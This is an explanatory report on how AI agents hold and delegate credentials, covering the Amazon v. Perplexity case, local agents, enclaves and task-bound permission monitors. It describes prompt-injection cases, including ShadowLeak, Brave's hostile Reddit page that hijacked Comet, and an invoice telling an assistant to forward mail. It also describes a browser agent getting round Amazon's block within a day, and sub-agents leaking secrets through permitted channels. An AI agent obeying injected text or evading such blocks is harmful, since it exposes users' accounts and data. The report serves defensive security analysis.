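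Another security company, Zenity Labs, showed in October the danger of giving an agent a broad role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how one message to a publicly accessible AgentCore agent could be enough to obtain that agent's AWS credentials. An attacker could then use them to reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored API keys. Storing a key outside the agent gives little protection if the agent's role lets it fetch that key or everyone else's.

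AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. But according to Zenity, the first step became harder in February, and AWS narrowed the default role sometime between June and late September. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December.

### Delegation between agents

An agent may also pass its access to other agents. In an analysis published on 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi ask what happens then if an attacker controls everything a model writes. They consider a system well governed only if, even then, the agent can't exceed its delegated authority, can't use a stolen credential elsewhere, and leaves a record of who was responsible.

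From this they derive eight requirements. Several, such as short-lived and sender-constrained credentials, are among the measures described above. Another is attenuation: authority can't grow as agents pass it on. If the first agent has permissions *C*₁ and gives a sub-agent permissions *C*₂, then *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁. Most important, in their view, software outside the model must make every authorization decision, because otherwise an attacker who controls the model also controls the decision.

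They compared these eight requirements with the default behaviour of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with MCP's authorization rules. None of the frameworks met any of the requirements. MCP met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others. It did not require permissions to shrink when one agent delegates to another.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, but they only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. Their two tables rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit records, so some of the ratings are clearly matters of judgement. Their main finding, that the frameworks don't check the specific values in a model's tool calls by default, is better supported. They report that another audit, by Mellafe Zuvic, found the same in an overlapping set of frameworks. None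 of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so developers who want these controls have to add them.

Real deployments can also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

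Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the delegated task, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks every tool call against that token. It withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

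They also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent, in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, the sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average. Without it, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100, because the comparison system was set up to give every sub-agent one token that covers everything. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or inside the frameworks they criticise.

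Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputies needs a qualification. They define a confused deputy as an agent whose actions are authorized but which injected text has turned to an attacker's purpose. An authorization check can stop such an agent only when the attacker wants something outside the narrowed permission. If Maya asks a sub-agent to research today's mail, and the task requires it to read her mailbox and open web pages, an attack like ShadowLeak needs no other permission.

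## Agents that run on the user's own device

The thefts at Drift and Composio exposed many accounts at once because one company held everyone's tokens. An agent on Maya's own computer can avoid such a central store. But a vendor that calls its agent "local" may mean that the device stores the credentials, that it carries out the actions, or that it runs the model. What still reaches the vendor depends on how many of these are true:

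| Kept on the device | What still reaches the vendor |
|---|---|
| Credentials only | The credential itself, whenever the vendor's servers act on the account, and whatever the agent reads |
| Credentials and actions | The user's requests and the pages or files the model needs to see |
| Credentials, actions and model | Nothing the task requires, though the vendor can still send updates |

Most agents built into browsers fit the second row. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical essay on such browsers, says that the model runs on the provider's servers in the vast majority of cases, so they receive most of what the agent sees.

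### What Comet sends to Perplexity

Comet is a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its inner workings are unusually well documented because Amazon sued over them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, describes three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an "Assistant" inside the browser that automates tasks, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with websites. If Maya asks the Assistant to buy printer paper on Amazon, the process goes roughly like this:

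1. The browser requests a page from Amazon, attaches her session cookie as any browser would, and displays the page.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity with her request. It may also send relevant browsing history.
3. Perplexity's model works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to open a particular product page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the cycle repeats.

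Perplexity said that users' credentials stay on their devices and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, citing the court record in its brief, agrees about passwords and adds that the browser also keeps Amazon's cookie on the device. Amazon's lawyer objected in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Those terms don't show that Perplexity collects passwords, and the design doesn't require it to. The model can use Maya's session without seeing the cookie, just as she does.

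If Maya asks the Assistant to reorder something, her past purchases appear on the screen, and Comet can send Perplexity a screenshot of them. Perplexity's servers also determine what the browser does next with her cookie. In this respect, Comet resembles a token broker on her laptop, because the model directs the use of a credential it never receives.

Running the model on the laptop as well would keep the pages there. According to Educated Guesswork, Perplexity could in principle ship a less powerful model with the browser. But text written by strangers would still reach that model, and a weaker model may be easier to mislead. The vendor could also change the model or its instructions through a software update.

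### Amazon's complaint

According to Kaba's letter, Perplexity's first shopping agent, a 2024 feature called "Buy with Pro", placed orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. The agent therefore acted under a service identity. Amazon complained that customers could have trouble returning what they had bought, and Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet, released the following year, acts inside each customer's own account, which is impersonation in the sense described earlier.

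Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet's agent on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours, according to the complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. After further warnings, Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

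Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. Kaba argued that a hidden agent makes it harder for Amazon to manage security risks and may miss the best price or delivery option. Perplexity replied, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that the only relevant access was "by users of the Comet browser, not by Perplexity". It also accused Amazon of caring more about showing advertisements than about making shopping easier. Both companies had money at stake, since an agent can ignore sponsored products and Amazon was developing its own shopping assistants.

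Part of the dispute concerned the User-Agent header, which a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork points out that other browsers built on Chrome's code, such as Vivaldi, mostly do the same, because many websites treat unfamiliar names badly. A header naming Comet would not have fully met Amazon's demand, because Maya can also click through Amazon's pages in Comet by hand. Amazon would need a separate signal to identify the agent's actions.

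### The user's permission and the platform's authorization

Maya permits Comet to act in her account, but Amazon decides who may use its computers and on what terms. When she linked Gmail to her cloud assistant, OAuth recorded both the user's and the service's permission, because the vendor had registered the assistant with Google, and Maya had approved it. A session cookie, by contrast, records only that she logged in.

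Amazon wants the agent to take only actions that fall within both the customer's privileges and the agent's own, which Amazon sets. In the notation used earlier for delegation, this is Priv(*U*) ∩ Priv(*A*), where *U* is the customer and *A* is the agent. Perplexity regards the agent as part of the customer's browser, so it considers the customer's privileges, Priv(*U*), to be enough.

On 9 March 2026 the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from Amazon's store. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, as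 Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case back. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer was therefore the person who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. This distinguished the case from Facebook's earlier victory over Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

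The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. They found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of lasting harm weak. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of powerful agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, and the August decision stood (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

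That decision concerns only the two hacking laws and rests only on the evidence available before a trial. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They also suggested that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose vendor contacts the website directly. Cooley therefore advises developers that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. A cloud-hosted agent that logs in to Amazon from its vendor's servers could carry that added risk.

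Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of giving the appeals court a false description of how Perplexity's own servers work (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depended heavily on how those servers work, so proof that the description was false would matter a great deal.

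The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that whatever users share goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. This addresses the risk of the model leaking credentials, but Amazon objected to Meta keeping them at all.

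### Who is acting when the laptop sends the request

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that if you cut the connection to Perplexity, "everything stops", so the customer can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that everything stops only because of where Perplexity runs its model. If the model ran on the laptop, the agent would keep shopping, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the essay also says that if a vendor used Maya's browser as a relay for its own traffic, most technologists would say the vendor was accessing the site, even though every request came from her machine.

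These examples show that where the software runs is a poor guide to who is responsible. The court's answer seems reasonable for deciding who "accesses" a computer under a law from 1986, but it doesn't show whose wishes a particular request serves. A request from Maya's laptop may be one she asked for, one the vendor inserted or one a web page induced, and Amazon receives her cookie in each case.

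Educated Guesswork describes two ways an attacker could reach a user's Amazon account through an agent: by placing hostile text on another site that the agent visits, or on Amazon itself, for example in a seller's product photo. A browser could reduce the first risk by keeping the agent's work on different sites separate. The second is harder to prevent because the agent has to read Amazon's pages to shop there. Amazon therefore had a real security problem to cite, though according to the essay it is probably no worse than the ordinary browser flaws that vendors regularly patch.

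Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated the first kind of attack in 2025. It placed hostile instructions on a Reddit page and asked Comet to summarise the page. The attack took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from their Gmail. Browsers stop scripts on one site from reading another site's pages, but the Assistant could read both and carry information between them.

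### Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's existing browser. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and usually instruct through a messaging app. It can run commands and edit files as well as use websites. Both normally rely on a hosted model, though OpenClaw users can choose a local one. They differ in what they can reach:

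| | Claude for Chrome | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in sessions | Those in the browser profile where the user installs it | Those in any browser profile the user connects |
| Files | Mainly documents open in the browser | Any file the user's account can read, unless a sandbox prevents it |
| Tokens | Uses cookies without having to read them | Keeps tokens and keys on disk, where its own commands may be able to read them |

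A local agent can be a confused deputy for other software on the same machine. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that any other extension in the browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Claude's extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked whether the click was real, so another extension could fake one. An extension without permission to read Gmail could therefore make Claude, which had that permission, read it.

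This missing check was much simpler than the one in ShadowLeak. Browsers mark whether a click came from the user or a script, so the extension could have checked this, but no such mark exists for the sentences in an email.

OpenClaw's flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the web page that people use to control the agent. The page held a token for giving the agent commands. Until a fix in late January, it would accept the agent's address from a link, connect without asking the user or checking that the address belonged to the user's own agent, and send the token. If Maya opened a hostile link, the attacker got the token and could command her agent. The security company depthfirst, which published the flaw, found that an attacker could also use the token to turn off the agent's approval prompts and its sandbox. Storing the token on Maya's computer did not protect it, because her own browser sent it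 to the attacker.

### No central vault, but no scope either

Local storage clearly protects better against large-scale theft. To steal as many tokens from laptops as the intruders took from Composio, an attacker would have to break into thousands of laptops or find a flaw in software that all the owners use. OpenClaw had such a flaw, but each victim still had to open a link.

Running the agent locally also restores some visibility for the employer. If an agent on Maya's work laptop sent out the data that ShadowLeak took, the request would pass through her employer's network, and the employer would have a chance to block it.

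The main drawback is that a browser session has no scope. Even the broad "gmail.modify" scope has limits, but an agent in Maya's signed-in browser can do anything that Gmail's website allows her to do. It can also use her bank, her employer's systems and every other site where she is logged in, without the separate approval that OAuth would require for each one. The sites' records are also less useful, since they show Maya's usual browser on her usual machine.

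For a person who wants help with one or two accounts, a cloud assistant with narrow tokens may therefore be safer against misuse than a local browser agent with access to everything. That advantage shrinks if the user first limits what the local agent can reach.

### Separate profiles and sandboxes

A browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions. Maya could create one for the agent and sign in there only to Amazon. A hostile page could still interfere with her shopping, but the agent would have no Gmail session to misuse. Educated Guesswork notes that an agent that shares none of the user's cookies or passwords might almost as well be on another machine. Such an agent can't buy anything in Maya's name, so she has to share at least one session for each useful task.

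A separate profile would also have prevented the fake clicks on Claude for Chrome, provided Maya had installed no other extension in that profile. This is probably the simplest protection for an ordinary user, but it is inconvenient because people want a browser agent so that it can use the accounts they are already signed in to.

An operating-system sandbox limits which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits regardless of the model's output, which makes a sandbox valuable for an agent like OpenClaw that runs commands. It could let the agent edit one project folder while blocking access to Maya's tax records and stored keys. But a sandbox doesn't control what the agent does within a website. If it allows connections to Gmail, it can't distinguish a reply Maya wanted from a message that forwards her contracts to a stranger.

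The OpenClaw case shows that a sandbox gives little protection if an attacker who obtains the agent's control token can use it to switch the sandbox off. The sandbox setting should be kept where neither the agent nor anyone commanding it remotely can change it.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Whatever a profile or sandbox permits, the last safeguard is often a prompt that asks the user to approve an action. Manifold rated the Claude for Chrome flaw high severity by default, but critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the agent read the data silently. The prompt therefore gave some protection, if the user paid attention to it.

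Research on older kinds of prompt gives reason for doubt. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

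People do heed some warnings, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in real use. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. The certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites. Whether people clicked through seemed to depend heavily on how a warning looked and how often they saw it.

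Figures for AI agents are scarcer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. A harmful request would therefore arrive among many routine ones, which is when people stop reading. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic had earlier found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe.

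This suggests saving prompts for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to a new address, and using profiles and sandboxes for the rest. The prompt also has to show the details that matter. "Allow Claude to read Gmail?" would look normal to Maya whether she or another extension had started the task. If the prompt shows the recipient and the text to be sent, she can check them, though she still has to notice that an unfamiliar address is wrong.

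## Enclaves that keep tokens from the server's operator

A local agent keeps Maya's credentials out of the vendor's vault, but it can't handle her mail while her laptop is off. An enclave is meant to give a cloud agent similar protection. It is a hardware-isolated environment on a server, and the server's operator should not be able to read its memory. The operator may be the assistant's vendor or the cloud company that rents the server to the vendor.

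Ordinary encryption can protect Maya's refresh token on disk and in transit, but the vendor's software has to decrypt the token to use it. While the decrypted token is in memory, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can read it.

### Checking the software before releasing a token

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism and uses enclaves to test a company's private AI model with someone else's private questions. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. No software, including the operator's, can read this key.

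The chip can also sign statements about the software in the enclave, and the manufacturer's certificates let outsiders verify the signatures. This makes remote attestation possible, in which a distant device checks what an enclave is running before it sends anything secret. For Maya's token, it could work like this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software is hashed before it runs. The resulting fingerprints are its measurements.
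2. The enclave creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. Maya's phone, or a key service acting for her, sends the enclave a new random number.
4. The chip's signing system produces a signed report that contains the measurements, the enclave's public key and the random number.
5. The phone verifies the signature and the random number, which shows that the report is fresh. It then compares the measurements with those of the software it is willing to trust.
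6. If everything matches, the phone uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends the token through it.

The enclave would also have to exchange Google's authorization code for the tokens itself, or the operator could copy them before they reached it.

A matching measurement shows that the enclave loaded the expected software, but that software may still be untrustworthy. If the approved program allows remote login, an administrator can log in after the check and change the program. Trask and colleagues therefore remove such features and build the software from public source code in a repeatable way, so that anyone who rebuilds it should get the same measurement. The chip's lowest-level firmware is closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that part, and they must also trust the manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude.

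### Private clouds at Google and Apple

The largest consumer systems of this kind protect the data people send to AI models. Google's Private AI Compute lets a phone use models too large to run on the device. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at the security company NCC Group reviewed it for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*.

The phone encrypts its request with a public key that comes with its software. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. The server that receives the request runs in an enclave and sends its attestation report to another service, Borg Prime. Keystore decrypts data for that server only after Borg Prime finds the report valid and issues a signed authorization. The phone relies on these two services to examine the report rather than doing so itself.

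Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue administrator, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google could get Borg Prime to approve a modified server that copies user data. They think Google will inevitably have some power of this kind, because the model has to work on unencrypted data and Google designs the chips that run it. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI.

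That argument shows that users must trust the maker of the hardware, but not that the same company must also decide which software is genuine. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would make changes to the programs harder to hide.

Apple divides these roles more widely. It launched Private Cloud Compute on its own chips in 2024. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple in effect owned the attestation keys. In 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including those where an agent uses tools. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation in those data centres depends on at least two independent vendors for the components most able to leak data. Apple also keeps a permanent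 ledger of the hardware and publishes the programs for inspection. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so users must still trust Apple's approval or the researchers who examine the programs. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

### Putting the agent inside

An agent needs more protection than a model that answers a single request, because it also holds credentials, keeps a memory and contacts other services. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system built to protect all of these together. Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and the language model on a protected graphics processor. Supervising software starts the agents, isolates them from one another and checks their requests to tools. A user can verify the whole system before sending it anything, and each result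 comes with a signed record of the agent, model and policy that produced it.

Other designs focus on the credential. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds an agent's keys and signs its requests. In the cloud, the keys become available only if the environment's attestation matches an expected measurement, and they last for one task. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation. NEAR AI's commercial product, IronClaw, runs an agent in an enclave. The company says IronClaw keeps credentials in an encrypted vault and adds them only to requests sent to addresses the user has approved.

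| System | What it protects | Whom or what users must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute | User data, against individual insiders | Google as a whole |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers | User data, against whoever runs the servers | Apple's approved software and the hardware makers |
| Omega | Agents, their memory and the model, against the cloud operator | AMD, Nvidia and Omega's own supervising software |

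### A curious operator

An administrator at the vendor who tried to copy Maya's token by reading the server's memory would get only encrypted data. The administrator could instead start a modified assistant that records every token, but its measurement would differ from the approved one, so the key service would not release anything to it.

This works only if the administrator can't also change the list of approved measurements. If the vendor controls that list, the enclave protects Maya from a dishonest employee but not from a decision by the company. Using an enclave can also require trusting the cloud company that hosts it. *πCreds* (2026) describes a service that uses access tokens inside an enclave on Google's cloud and issues statements about the results without revealing the tokens. Google signs the enclave's attestation, so anyone who relies on it has to trust Google as well as Intel,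 which made the processor.

The operator can also switch the enclave off. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for agents, stresses that the technology doesn't guarantee availability (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026).

### An intruder on the host

An intruder who takes over the hypervisor has much the same powers as the administrator and faces the same obstacles. This is an improvement over an ordinary server, where the intruder could read every token in use.

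The protection isn't complete, because activity outside the enclave can reveal something about what happens inside. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from traces such as timing and the use of shared processor memory. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its advice on writing the protected software. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* summarises a report of how a malicious hypervisor could undermine the integrity of a protected virtual machine by changing a system setting. Neither attack requires physical access to the server.

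An enclave also gives little help if an intruder gets in through a flaw in the approved program. The measurement describes the software as it was loaded, so it may stay the same after someone takes control of the running program. Omega explicitly assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when it was checked. If Composio had put its whole tool-running environment inside an enclave, the attackers' code would have run inside it too. Keeping the tokens in a smaller, separate enclave would have made them harder to copy, though the attackers might still have been able to request actions with them.

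### The author of an email

Suppose Maya's assistant runs in a flawless enclave and a stranger sends her an email like the one in ShadowLeak. The enclave receives the email over an encrypted connection, and the model reads it in protected memory and follows its instructions. The approved program attaches Maya's token to the resulting Gmail request, as it should. It then uses another encrypted connection to send out the private details it finds.

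Attestation can't detect this because the email is data, not part of the measured software. The phone checks the measurement *m* = *H*(*P*), where *P* is the program, including its model. But the agent's action depends on both *P* and the text it reads, *x*. A hostile email changes *x*, which may change the action but not *m*.

In Gallo's terms, the enclave protects the deputy's privileges from theft but doesn't restrict whose wishes the deputy serves. Forough and colleagues likewise say that enclaves can't prevent the effects of prompt injection, and that an authenticated tool can still return harmful instructions.

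An enclave can make such a leak harder to notice. In the ShadowLeak case, OpenAI could have compared the mail with the outgoing request. If the agent had run in an enclave that kept OpenAI's staff out, only the approved software could have made that comparison. Running such a check inside an enclave is feasible, since Google does this with the filters that check its models' responses.

Attestation can then prove that such a check is in place and that the operator hasn't removed it. For example, Omega's supervising software can block email to any address that isn't on a list, and the agent can't change that rule. But it is the rule that blocks the email, and it could also run on an ordinary server. Ganesan accepts that injected text can still misuse any service the agent is allowed to use. Writing rules that follow the user's task is a separate problem.

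### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections against a curious operator by placing a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Cost of the device | Affected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type |

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affected protections from both Intel and AMD. Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, both worked on older memory. TEE.fail, published in October, extended the threat to newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000.

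Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. This is worse than reading one enclave's memory, because the key let them sign false reports. A phone that received such a report would release Maya's token to an unprotected machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected graphics processors while running the work without protection.

The underlying weakness is a compromise made to protect more memory. Early enclaves on personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, designers used weaker encryption and dropped some safeguards against tampering.

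The manufacturers replied that their products do not promise to resist physical attacks. Intel maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

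The manufacturers published this limit in advance, but Schneier's objection matters more to Maya because the operator she wants protection from owns the building. If the operator is a large cloud company with guarded data centres, the attacks mainly mean that she has to trust its physical security. If it is an unknown company with a few servers of its own, an attestation report is now much weaker evidence.

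Repairs have been limited. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption on current processors. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known data centre, or by accepting only particular chips. Apple's hardware ledger and its use of two vendors should also make a single stolen key less useful. AMD released firmware fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that requires physical access, although *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* classes that flaw as outside AMD's threat model too. The Hacker News describes a later attack, DDRop, that works against both Intel's and AMD's server protections with a device costing under $200.

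### Speed, debugging and inspection

Enclaves no longer slow most computation much. Trask and colleagues put their system's overhead at less than 5%, and *AgenTEE* (2026) measured less than 5.15% for agents in protected environments on Arm-based devices.

Agents that start often or use many components can have more overhead. In Omega's tests, each step of a task took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though the system can reuse most of these results. The prototype lacked part of the planned isolation between agents and the supervising software. Bodea and colleagues estimated that adding it would barely slow the system.

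Debugging becomes harder because the tools engineers use to investigate faults could also expose users' data. If Maya's assistant fails on an unusual email, nobody at the vendor can log in to investigate the failure. Google removes as much user data as it can from crash reports and requires more than one person to approve access to the reports.

Someone also has to inspect the approved code, and inspect it again after every update, because each new version has a new measurement. Maya can rely on an auditor for this. If the build is repeatable, a single honest outsider can also expose a substituted program by rebuilding the approved code and getting a different measurement. But inspection works much better for ordinary code than for a language model. A reviewer can confirm that the program never writes tokens to a log, but can't read a model's billions of numerical weights to make sure it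 won't obey a stranger's email.

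## Permissions bound to a task and to the source of an instruction

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise the March invoices in her mailbox and email the summary to her accountant, whose address she types into the request. One invoice is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward all the invoices to another address. The assistant needs permission to both read and send mail for Maya's task, so withholding either permission would block the task as well as the forwarding. The system needs another check to distinguish the email Maya requested from the forwarding the stranger wanted.

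### Permitting a tool and authorizing a call

A developer who gives a model a tool for sending email has, by default, permitted every email the tool can send. Authorizing a single call permits only one use of the tool with particular arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as the recipient and the text. Agent software often checks that arguments have the right form, but a stranger's address passes that check because it is a valid email address.

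Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments. The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which each designate one resource. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a mandatory check that compares the actual argument values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check itself fails. None of the three toolkits had one by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex find the tool by name and run it with the model's values. Stripe's toolkit lets a business restrict which operations an agent may perform, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

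Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a fixed request, standing in for the output of a misled model, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system. The same request failed when it went through ScopeGate, a control of Mellafe Zuvic's own design, which allows a call only if it meets these conditions:

- The policy covers the tool.
- Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, are on an approved list.
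- Any payment is within a set limit.
- Where the policy requires it, the call has a key that prevents the same action from happening twice.

The operator must write the entire policy. If a model wrote any part of it, text that corrupted the request could also corrupt the rule.

ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. The tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number. ScopeGate also refused 29 unauthorized requests from a model that was shown the reason for each refusal and tried again, and it allowed all ten legitimate requests in a separate test. These tests were small, and ScopeGate's designer ran them. The finding about the toolkits is firmer because anyone can inspect the same code, but it concerns only their defaults.

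In Maya's case, a list of approved recipients that includes her accountant would stop the email to the stranger. But the list stays the same whatever she asks for. If it also includes her customers, a line in an invoice could get the assistant to send those customers her other suppliers' invoices, and every check would pass.

### DelegateGuard's narrowing grants

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tie permissions to a single task. A trusted component turns the user's authorization into a grant, and a monitor outside the model compares every action with that grant. If Maya's assistant gave the formatting of the summary to a sub-agent, the two grants might look like this:

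| | Assistant | Formatting sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | invoices/summarise | invoices/summarise/format |
| Data | Invoices | Invoices |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | Maya's screen, the accountant | Maya's screen |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

The monitor allows an action only if the requesting agent holds the grant and the grant covers the action's purpose, data, operation and destination. The mailbox connector labels the data as invoices, so the monitor does not have to infer this from the text.

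As in Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, authority can't grow when one agent delegates to another. The stranger's line therefore fails with both agents, because neither is allowed to send anything to the new address or to create a helper that is. If Maya cancels the task, the monitor revokes the assistant's grant and every grant derived from it. Otherwise, a queued sub-agent might start work after she had cancelled.

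Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office tasks, including contract summaries and code reviews, with 45 attacks. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, requested the harmful action in 42 and 44 cases. DelegateGuard blocked every request, but any correct monitor would have done so, because each attack needed something outside the grant. A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the granted authority, for example by removing the label from confidential data:

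| Control | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules based only on data labels | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing content | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list at preventing leaks, but it blocked ten further actions, all of which the fixed list allowed. In five of these cases, a sub-agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

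These results depend on a good initial grant. When the researchers added one external destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. The prototype builds grants from templates and doesn't interpret free-form requests like Maya's. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes building grants from four sources: the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tools' descriptions and the agent's runtime environment. Each source supplies only its own parts of the grant, which can never exceed what the user authorized.

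### Leaks through a permitted channel

DelegateGuard's three leaks all occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a monitor of this type, which ignores the content and length of messages, can't stop an agent from leaking secrets through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe.

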